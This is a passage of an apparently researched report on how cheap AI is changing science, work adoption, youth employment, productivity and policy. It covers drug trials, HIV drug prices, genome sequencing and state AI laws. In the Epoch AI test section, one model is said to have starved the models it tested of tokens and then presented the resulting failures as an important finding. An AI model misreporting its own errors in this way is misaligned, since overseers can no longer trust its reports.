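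Checking also takes some of the time saved. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a separate study of ChatGPT users, found that scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests.

A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month gains nothing directly when AI raises its supply of ideas from ten to fifteen a month. After a year it has run the same number of tests and has 60 untested ideas. But if AI also helps it choose the best ten each month, it may make more discoveries with the same equipment. Better choices can partly substitute for more experiments, so σ in science isn't zero.

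Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI could speed up discovery. If AI did all the non-physical work, output in computing and mathematics would rise 15- to 16-fold on the same budget, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In biology, chemistry and materials science it would rise only three- to fourfold, because researchers there spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With current AI, the estimated gains are 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry. These estimates rest on assumed costs and don't fully count equipment and materials, so the laboratory figures may be too high.

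Drug development shows how long the physical part can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and a molecule to act on it, the drug rentosertib. That took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. On 9 September 2026, Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test regulators usually require before approval. Its lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. If the AI had finished its part instantly, approval would come about 18 months sooner, which is still 2028 at the earliest.

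As AI took over more of the work in mathematics, checking the results quickly became the bottleneck. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, wrote in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves roughly 400 without it. If each took a week to check, one expert would need about eight years.

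But computers can take over much of this checking. A computer-checked proof is correct, and people only have to confirm that it proves the statement they wanted. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts such fields, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation as the most urgent question for science funders. Mathematicians can probably remove this bottleneck within a few years by having AI write more proofs in a form computers can check. Medical researchers can't do the same until simulations or laboratory tests can replace tests on patients.

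### HIV drugs after the price collapse

In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost about $10,000 or more per patient. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350, a fall of about 97%. The table shows later prices alongside the World Health Organization's estimates of how many people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment.

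| Year | Lowest price for a year's treatment | People on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $350 | 0.2 million |
| 2003 | About $140 | 0.4 million |
| 2007 | About $100 | 3 million |

Nearly all the fall in price came before nearly all the growth in treatment. At the end of 2003, about 6 million people in these countries needed the drugs, but only 7% were getting them. Worldwide deaths from AIDS peaked in 2004, three years after Cipla's offer.

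Most patients couldn't afford even $350 a year, so someone else had to pay. Drugs alone for 6 million people would have cost $60 billion a year at the old price and $2.1 billion at Cipla's. The lower price made a global programme imaginable, but donors still had to create it. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States announced a $15 billion programme, PEPFAR, in 2003.

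Patents and politics added to the delay. Governments agreed in November 2001 that trade rules shouldn't stop countries from protecting public health, but some donors took years to accept generics. South Africa's government resisted providing treatment until 2003. Clinics also needed tests, reliable supplies and trained staff. The World Health Organization helped by simplifying its treatment guidelines so nurses could do more of the work and patients could take a single combined pill.

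By 2012 nearly 10 million people in these countries were on treatment. A decade is fast for a health system, and the expansion probably would not have happened without the collapse in price. But someone in 2001 who watched only the price would have expected access to jump several years earlier than it did.

### Genome sequencing

The price of reading a human genome once fell about as fast as the price of AI is falling now. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it dropped roughly ninefold a year, from about $7 million in October 2007 to $47,000 in January 2010, as new machines read millions of DNA fragments at once. National programmes and research projects grew much later.

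| Year | Approximate cost of one genome | A milestone in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $7 million | First genomes of named individuals |
| 2012 | $7,000 | 1,092 people in the 1000 Genomes Project |
| 2018 | $1,000 | 100,000 genomes in an English health-service project |
| 2023 | $500 | About 490,000 people in UK Biobank, a research database |

These milestones show the order of events, though they are not a count of every genome. By 2012 the price had fallen a thousandfold in five years, but hardly any patients had benefited.

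A genome sequence is only one input to the diagnosis a patient wants. Every genome differs from the reference version at millions of places, and specialists have to work out which difference, if any, explains an illness. In a pilot of the English project, sequencing led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of patients with rare diseases. Schwarze and colleagues (2020) calculated that a British laboratory spent £7,050 on each rare-disease case, which usually meant sequencing the patient and both parents. That was several times the headline price of three genomes, partly because the laboratory couldn't run its machines as cheaply as the largest centres. Healthy people had little reason to buy a sequence, because they could rarely act on the results.

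The same fall in price suddenly changed another good, prenatal testing. In 2011, companies began selling a test that sequences fragments of fetal DNA from the mother's blood to look for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Millions of women had taken it within about six years. Doctors used the test to answer a specific question and already knew what to do with the result, and it spared many women a riskier procedure. Both goods relied on cheap sequencing, but the test needed much less new knowledge.

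### Which goods could become available suddenly

The sudden-access case fits goods that consist mostly of information, that users can act on without much help, and that are easy to check. Prescription renewals, explanations of a diagnosis, routine legal forms and much software come close where the law allows them. Access to tutoring also fits, but learning still depends on the student's effort.

Cheaper AI doesn't make surgery, nursing or housing cheap, and new medicines are harder to classify. AI may supply many more drug candidates while trials limit how many reach patients, so approvals could appear to stagnate for several years and then rise sharply. Jones and Tonetti's model implies a similar delay for the whole economy. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also hasten its dangers, because someone misusing AI needs to break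 only one essential part of a system.

Rising chatbot use isn't enough to show that an important good has become widely available. Better evidence would combine the price of the finished good, the number of people who get it and what happens to them afterwards.

| Good | Evidence that would support sudden access |
|---|---|
| Prescription renewals | Fewer patients in Utah run out of medicine than in similar states, without more harm from wrong prescriptions |
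| Legal help | Fewer tenants and debtors lose because they never answered the claim |
| Tutoring | Students who couldn't afford a tutor do better in exams taken without AI |
| New medicines | The time from choosing a drug candidate to approval falls well below eight years |

Utah may provide the earliest answer, because its waiver began on a known date and its results can be compared with other states'. If renewals stay at $4 but patients' access to medicine doesn't improve, the doctor's fee was probably not what limited their access.

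## How fast people and firms are changing what they do

Cheap AI changes the price of prescriptions and contracts only once people and firms use it to produce them. How fast this is happening depends on the measure. More than a billion people use AI, but workers use it for only a small share of their working time, and few organisations seem to have reorganised their work around it.

### How many people use AI

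OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Alphabet's count is looser, because it includes people who open the app only once a month. The two figures can't be added, since many people use both services. In both figures, a student who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

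Surveys of workers are more informative. Gallup polled 23,717 American employees in February 2026, and half said they used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). But 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a similar question every quarter in their Real-Time Population Survey. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg.

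Figures for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 41% of workers used it. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. TechInformed lists several reasons for these differences, including how the questions were worded, how much use counted as adoption, and what executives knew about their staff.

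Differences in firm size alone could produce such a spread. Suppose a country has 10 firms with 300 employees each and 90 firms with 10 each. If all the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 79% of workers. If just over half of their employees use it, about 41% of all workers do.

### How much work goes through it

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the newest paper from the Real-Time Population Survey team, measures how deeply AI has entered each occupation and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of job tasks, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks. People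 who do very similar work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to the tasks that make up each occupation. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in its first report a year earlier. These figures give an impression of deeper use, but they show how many kinds of work people have tried with Claude, not what share of workers use it. A few accountants could cause many accounting tasks to be counted even if their colleagues never used Claude. Bick and colleagues also find that measures based on chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share.

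The time workers spend using AI is a better guide to its effect on the economy. According to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), American workers used generative AI during 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, and estimated that it saved them about 1.6% of all working hours.

A newer survey, reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), gives similar results. It asked recent users how much longer their work would have taken without AI. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four hours and another 15% said more. If the last group saved six hours on average, the average user saved about two hours a week. Four in ten workers use AI in a given week, so the average saving across all workers is 0.8 hours, or 2% of a 40-hour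 week.

In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans and found that about one in five delegated work to AI. Epoch AI cautions that delegating a task to AI doesn't necessarily replace the worker. An employee who delegates a weekly report may spend the time on something else.

### How far firms have reorganised

Organisational change is the hardest of the three to measure, because a firm can't easily report it with a yes or a no. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. That figure is old, and respondents could interpret "fundamentally" in very different ways.

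A French survey from early 2026 gives indirect evidence of how fast firms are changing. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, questioned about 7,000 firms and found that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The share ranged from 64% of the smallest firms to more than 80% of those with 500 or more employees. Most users applied it in support functions, and 31% of users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. Firms most often named a lack of uses for it as their main obstacle (38%).

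Such an answer may depend as much on the firms as on AI, because a manager who looks only for point solutions, which leave the rest of the process unchanged, may find few. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now using AI to improve how a firm is organised, rather than adopting it. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but didn't expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, customers will see little of the early gain.

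### Faster than the personal computer?

By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. That is nearly three times the 19.7% that Bick and colleagues report for personal computers three years after the IBM PC appeared in 1981. The internet had reached 30.1% three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

AI has gained users faster than the PC did, but much of that lead disappears at work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that workers had taken up AI about as fast as they had taken up PCs. Employers bought computers early because they were useful for accounts and typing, while most households had little reason to spend $1,565 on even the most basic IBM PC. A chatbot needs no such purchase, so comparing total users exaggerates how much faster people are changing what they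 do.

How quickly personal computers and AI seem to have spread also depends on the starting dates chosen. Shops were selling personal computers by 1977, and developers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Counting from these earlier dates makes the early growth of both technologies look slower.

It is too early to compare the effects of AI and computers on productivity. American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC came out. The same delay after ChatGPT would last until late 2036, so productivity figures could be weak in 2026 even if AI is spreading much faster than computers did.

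### Why high scores don't yet mean high use

One explanation for shallow use is that models still fail at ordinary work more often than people would expect from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and graders checked the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

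*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65%. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

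In the next round, a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

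A few failures can make a piece of work unusable, even with a score as high as 82%. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements, the client insists on all ten, and the AI's chance of meeting each is independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because real failures tend to cluster on the same difficult jobs. But they may help explain why use could stay shallow for years while scores rise, and then deepen quickly. Epoch AI has already seen this on a small scale. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

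The test is a limited guide to the economy, because Epoch AI's work is specialised and its standard is demanding. A small business that can't afford a designer might gladly use the cluttered chart. A model can also be useful without finishing a job alone, as the hours that workers say they save suggest. But a firm that has to check and repair every output still pays for most of the human labour, so it has less reason to reorganise.

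### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do, and compares employment across the groups since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

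Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group.

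The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and less because of dismissals and resignations. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help them do the work themselves, employment was flat or rising. One possible reason is that AI is good at the written-down knowledge that graduates bring from their courses, but less good at what people learn on the job.

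Economists at Google instead blamed the gap on interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow and expand, and technology firms hire many young people when they expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several objections to their own results that are harder to dismiss. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, though education could be the route by which AI has its effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They therefore present their results as early warning signs and do not claim that AI caused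 the gap. Researchers have found similar declines in Britain and the United States, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, but these began in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so it is unlikely to have caused the earliest part of the declines.

The 19% is also not the share of young people who lost work to AI. If 10 of 100 workers in exposed jobs move to other jobs that also had 100 workers, the two groups end up with 90 and 110, a gap of 18% with nobody out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment at ages 22 to 25 was about 2% lower than in November 2022, so much of the gap probably reflects young people working in different occupations. Still, many of them may have wanted the jobs they didn't get, and employment at every older age had grown.

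### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, reports a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net also reports that junior hiring for office jobs has fallen 28%, and that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate.

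Yet firms that used AI intensively had not changed their total employment significantly more than others. Both findings can be true because fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and normally replaces the 10 who leave each year. If only seven leave and it hires seven, it still has 100 employees, but three fewer newcomers get a job there. The drop in hiring doesn't show up in total employment, and it doesn't mean the firm has fewer jobs.

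The link between AI and employment is weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, and trade disputes and weak consumer confidence were also hurting the economy.

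The Bank of Canada nevertheless found that unemployed people had more difficulty than before finding work in highly exposed occupations, relative to other occupations. Workers in the highly exposed occupations didn't lose or leave their jobs more often. This resembles the American and French pattern, but the Bank measured the change from 2019, so part of it may predate generative AI.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The American study measures the gap between young workers who are more exposed to AI and those who are less exposed, and the French one shows that a firm can slow its hiring without changing size. If a weak economy cut hiring everywhere in Canada, any smaller effect of AI would be hard to detect. The effects may also really differ between countries, because firms use AI differently and labour laws make hiring riskier in some countries than in others.

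All three comparisons share a weakness because they rely on exposure, which describes what AI could do, not what employers have done with it. The seemingly more direct comparison, between firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't, could also mislead. Growing firms may adopt AI sooner, and firms that expect to adopt it later may already be hiring less. There is fairly good evidence that young people in the United States and France are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

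### Productivity and growth

American labour productivity grew by 2.16% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year between 2015 and 2019. Bick and colleagues calculate that this left productivity 1.9 percentage points above its earlier trend, and that the time workers said they saved with AI could account for up to 1.3 points. Industries whose workers saved more time also tended to have faster productivity growth, but those industries may have been improving for other reasons.

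Even if AI contributed 1.3 points, that is about half a point a year. The computer boom that began around 1995 raised American productivity growth from about 1.5% to about 3% a year for almost a decade.

Economists disagree about the more recent figures. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that the rising part of the J-curve had begun, with firms benefiting from earlier investment in reorganisation. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued the same month that AI was visible everywhere except in the economic data.

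Brynjolfsson's estimate shows how easily a single year's figure can change. He relied on a forecast that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. That difference alone lowers growth over the year by about 0.6 percentage points.

Economic growth is an even weaker measure of AI adoption, because a data centre counts towards output while it is being built, even if the firms that will rent its chips haven't yet changed how they work. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025.

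Firms have seen little effect. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% said it had made no difference to their employment or productivity in the previous three years. Executives might overlook small savings spread across many employees, so the survey doesn't rule out the gain that Bick and colleagues estimate.

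### What forecasters expect

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In the United States, a 0.7% cut would be about 1.1 million jobs. Amodei has warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, a change many times larger. Executives know their own plans better than he does, but they can't know how many customers they might lose to a new competitor that uses AI throughout its business.

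For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, in April and May. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

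These dates are weaker evidence for slow change than they seem. The milestone requires AI to overtake "every occupation", so a single profession could delay it for decades after AI had overtaken most of the others. The panel also answered before the models of late 2026 appeared. On the other hand, the question was about what AI will be able to do, and if adoption takes years after that, the economic effects in the last occupations would come even later.

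Forecasts about particular workplaces can have much shorter timelines. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. He still predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Signs of slow diffusion and signs of a shock

The two accounts predict different patterns in the same statistics.

| What to watch | Slow diffusion | Shock | Evidence so far |
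|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of use | The share of tasks that most workers do with AI rises gradually | Most workers in many occupations hand over much of their work within a year or two | Half or more of workers use AI for under 3% of tasks |
| Jobs | Firms hire less but lay off few people | Layoffs rise sharply in exposed occupations | Less hiring of young people, no wave of layoffs |
| Who is affected | Mainly newcomers | Experienced workers as well | In the United States, mainly ages 22 to 25 |
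| Pay | Little change | Pay falls in exposed occupations | No comparable divergence in American base pay |
| Productivity | A small or delayed rise | A large rise within a few years | A modest rise with uncertain causes |

Most of the evidence fits slow diffusion better than sudden change. The strongest evidence for sudden change is the widening gap among young Americans, but growth of four percentage points in 11 months is also consistent with gradual change. Faster widening, or a similar gap among workers in their thirties and forties, would be more alarming. Falling pay would be another warning, because workers may accept less to keep jobs that AI can do more cheaply.

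These figures show no shock, but that is only moderately reassuring. The ADP sample covers only full-time employees, so it leaves out freelancers, who could lose work first. Its main panel also leaves out firms founded after January 2021, where much of the reorganisation may happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers may not represent new businesses well.

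The data are also somewhat dated. The payroll records end in June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the model that came closest to meeting Epoch AI's standard, so they show how employers responded to AI that was less reliable than what they can buy now.

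## Whether social rules change step by step or all at once

In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman expected new rules on work and welfare to arrive gradually. Ten months later, OpenAI wrote in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Altman's forecast of slow change doesn't contradict OpenAI's later call for fast change, but if both are right, the rules will fall far behind the economy.

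### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the company's 20 ideas. The most ambitious is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. To pay 340 million Americans $1,000 each a year from a 4% annual return, the fund would need $8.5 trillion. Altman's 2021 plan specified a yearly levy of 2.5% on large companies and land, but the 2026 paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund.

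OpenAI also suggests taxing capital more, because taxes on wages shrink if AI replaces workers. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $10,000. Social Security, the American public pension system, loses $7,440 a year in payroll tax. If the firm keeps the $50,000 saving as profit, the federal corporate tax of 21% brings in $10,500. But if competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, there is no extra profit to tax. This may be why the paper also mentions taxes on automated labour, which wouldn't depend on profits.

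Another idea is to try a 32-hour week without a pay cut. A firm that moves from 40 hours to 32 breaks even only if its workers produce 25% more per hour. AI currently saves the average American worker about 0.8 hours a week, a tenth of the eight hours required.

The safety-net proposal deals most directly with the slowness of politics. Unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of AI-driven job losses passed preset levels, then fall again as conditions stabilised, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis. Choosing the measure is difficult. Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations, and a trigger based on layoffs would miss firms that stop hiring. A simpler trigger would ignore the cause, like the American programme that since 1970 has extended unemployment benefits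 in states where unemployment passes a threshold.

### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Paul Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, contrasts OpenAI's paper with its lobbying. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Nemitz also objects that most of the paper's proposals are voluntary. For example, the paper proposes encouraging employers to test a shorter week, whereas German car workers won a 35-hour week through binding agreements.

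Other critics were harsher about OpenAI's motive, though kinder about the paper's content. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the ideas on audits and incident reports, but pointed out that OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a campaign group that had attacked the sponsor of a New York law with similar aims. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, was more sympathetic because he thought politicians had produced nothing as comprehensive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argues in *Welcome to the Machine* that practical reforms would be enough and that some companies benefit from a sense of crisis.

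A self-interested company can still have good ideas, so its motives are little help in judging whether a wealth fund would work, but they matter more for predicting whether one will be created. Leicht suggested that OpenAI could use its political money and lobbyists to promote the agenda. Such spending would be better evidence of its intentions than another paper.

### Why policy tends to change in bursts

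The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a general theory of sudden political change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from biology, where it describes species that stay much the same for a long time and then change quickly. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, who make minor adjustments. A policy changes abruptly when people start to see the issue differently and opponents take it to a new venue, such as a court or a state government.

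One of Baumgartner and Jones's cases is American nuclear power. In the 1950s a few officials, legislators and companies controlled the policy and presented the technology as progress. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and challenged it in the courts and the states. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. The two researchers later found the same pattern in government budgets, where most yearly changes were tiny but very large ones were more common than a bell curve would predict.

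A simple model shows how steady pressure can produce such bursts. Suppose technology makes one rule obsolete each year, and a parliament acts only when ten are obsolete. It does nothing for a decade and then replaces all ten at once. Now suppose one rule becomes obsolete in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and the number keeps doubling. By the end of the fourth year, 15 rules are obsolete and the parliament starts work on a reform. If the reform takes two years, another 48 rules become obsolete in the meantime. The reform comes sooner than in the first case, but it replaces less than a quarter of the rules that are obsolete by then.

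### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is a warning about how long social rules can lag behind technology. The economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) found that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 before wages began to catch up. Other historians estimate faster wage growth, so the length of the pause is disputed.

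In Allen's account, new machines made capital more valuable, and wages rose once owners had reinvested enough of their profits. This resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model. New laws came slowly and were not the main reason the pause in wage growth ended. Parliament first regulated cotton mills in 1802, appointed factory inspectors in 1833 and limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day in 1847.

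Output per worker grew by about 0.8% a year during the pause. If AI raised it by 5% a year while wages stood still, the same gap between output and wages would open in six and a half years. A government that took 45 years to respond, as Parliament did, would be decades too late.

### Did the Depression cause the New Deal?

OpenAI's paper cites the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reforms during the Great Depression. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. By the end of 1938, Congress had protected workers' right to bargain collectively, created Social Security and set a national minimum wage.

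Many of the ideas in these laws had a long history in the states, even though the change looks sudden at the national level. Massachusetts passed a minimum-wage law for women in 1912, Wisconsin adopted unemployment insurance in 1932, and more than half the states had old-age pension laws by 1935. The effects also came more slowly than the laws. Social Security paid its first monthly pensions in 1940, and it initially excluded farm and domestic workers.

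Comparisons with other periods suggest that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for such reforms. Britain introduced public pensions in 1908 and health and unemployment insurance in 1911 without a depression. The United States had a severe depression in the 1890s but created no national social insurance. The Depression of the 1930s probably made Congress act when it did, but Congress could act quickly because reformers had spent decades designing and testing the measures.

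Nemitz stresses that workers and voters won the New Deal against corporate resistance. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an opinion essay, goes further and describes Social Security as a concession to prevent armed revolution. Employers fought hard against the collective bargaining law, but the heads of General Electric and Standard Oil of New Jersey sat on the council that advised the government on Social Security. So business involvement doesn't by itself make a reform a sham, although workers in the 1930s could use strikes and votes to press for what companies didn't offer.

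### State laws and a European delay

The states are again moving before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits start in 2028.

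Anthropic supported all three laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company first asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

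The European Union started earlier but has delayed part of its law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

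During the first 16-month delay, the price of a given level of AI would halve at Zhu's rate and fall about 30-fold at Roodman and Bye's. An employer may be able to afford far more automated screening before the duties begin. But the EU can act quickly on a narrow harm that nearly everyone condemns. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban applied just over four months after the amendment took effect.

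### The 2026 elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, but the result made strong national AI legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing of the most powerful models, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role and reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races.

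Voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory, since opponents who couldn't get a law through Congress found another venue. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If so, the measures may slow construction without addressing those worries.

Pressure can also build for years without producing a law. The journalist Casey Newton compares AI with social media, which Congress debated after 2016 but never meaningfully regulated, leaving most of the job to judges and juries. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports his warning that AI is developing much faster.

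### Proposals to slow AI down

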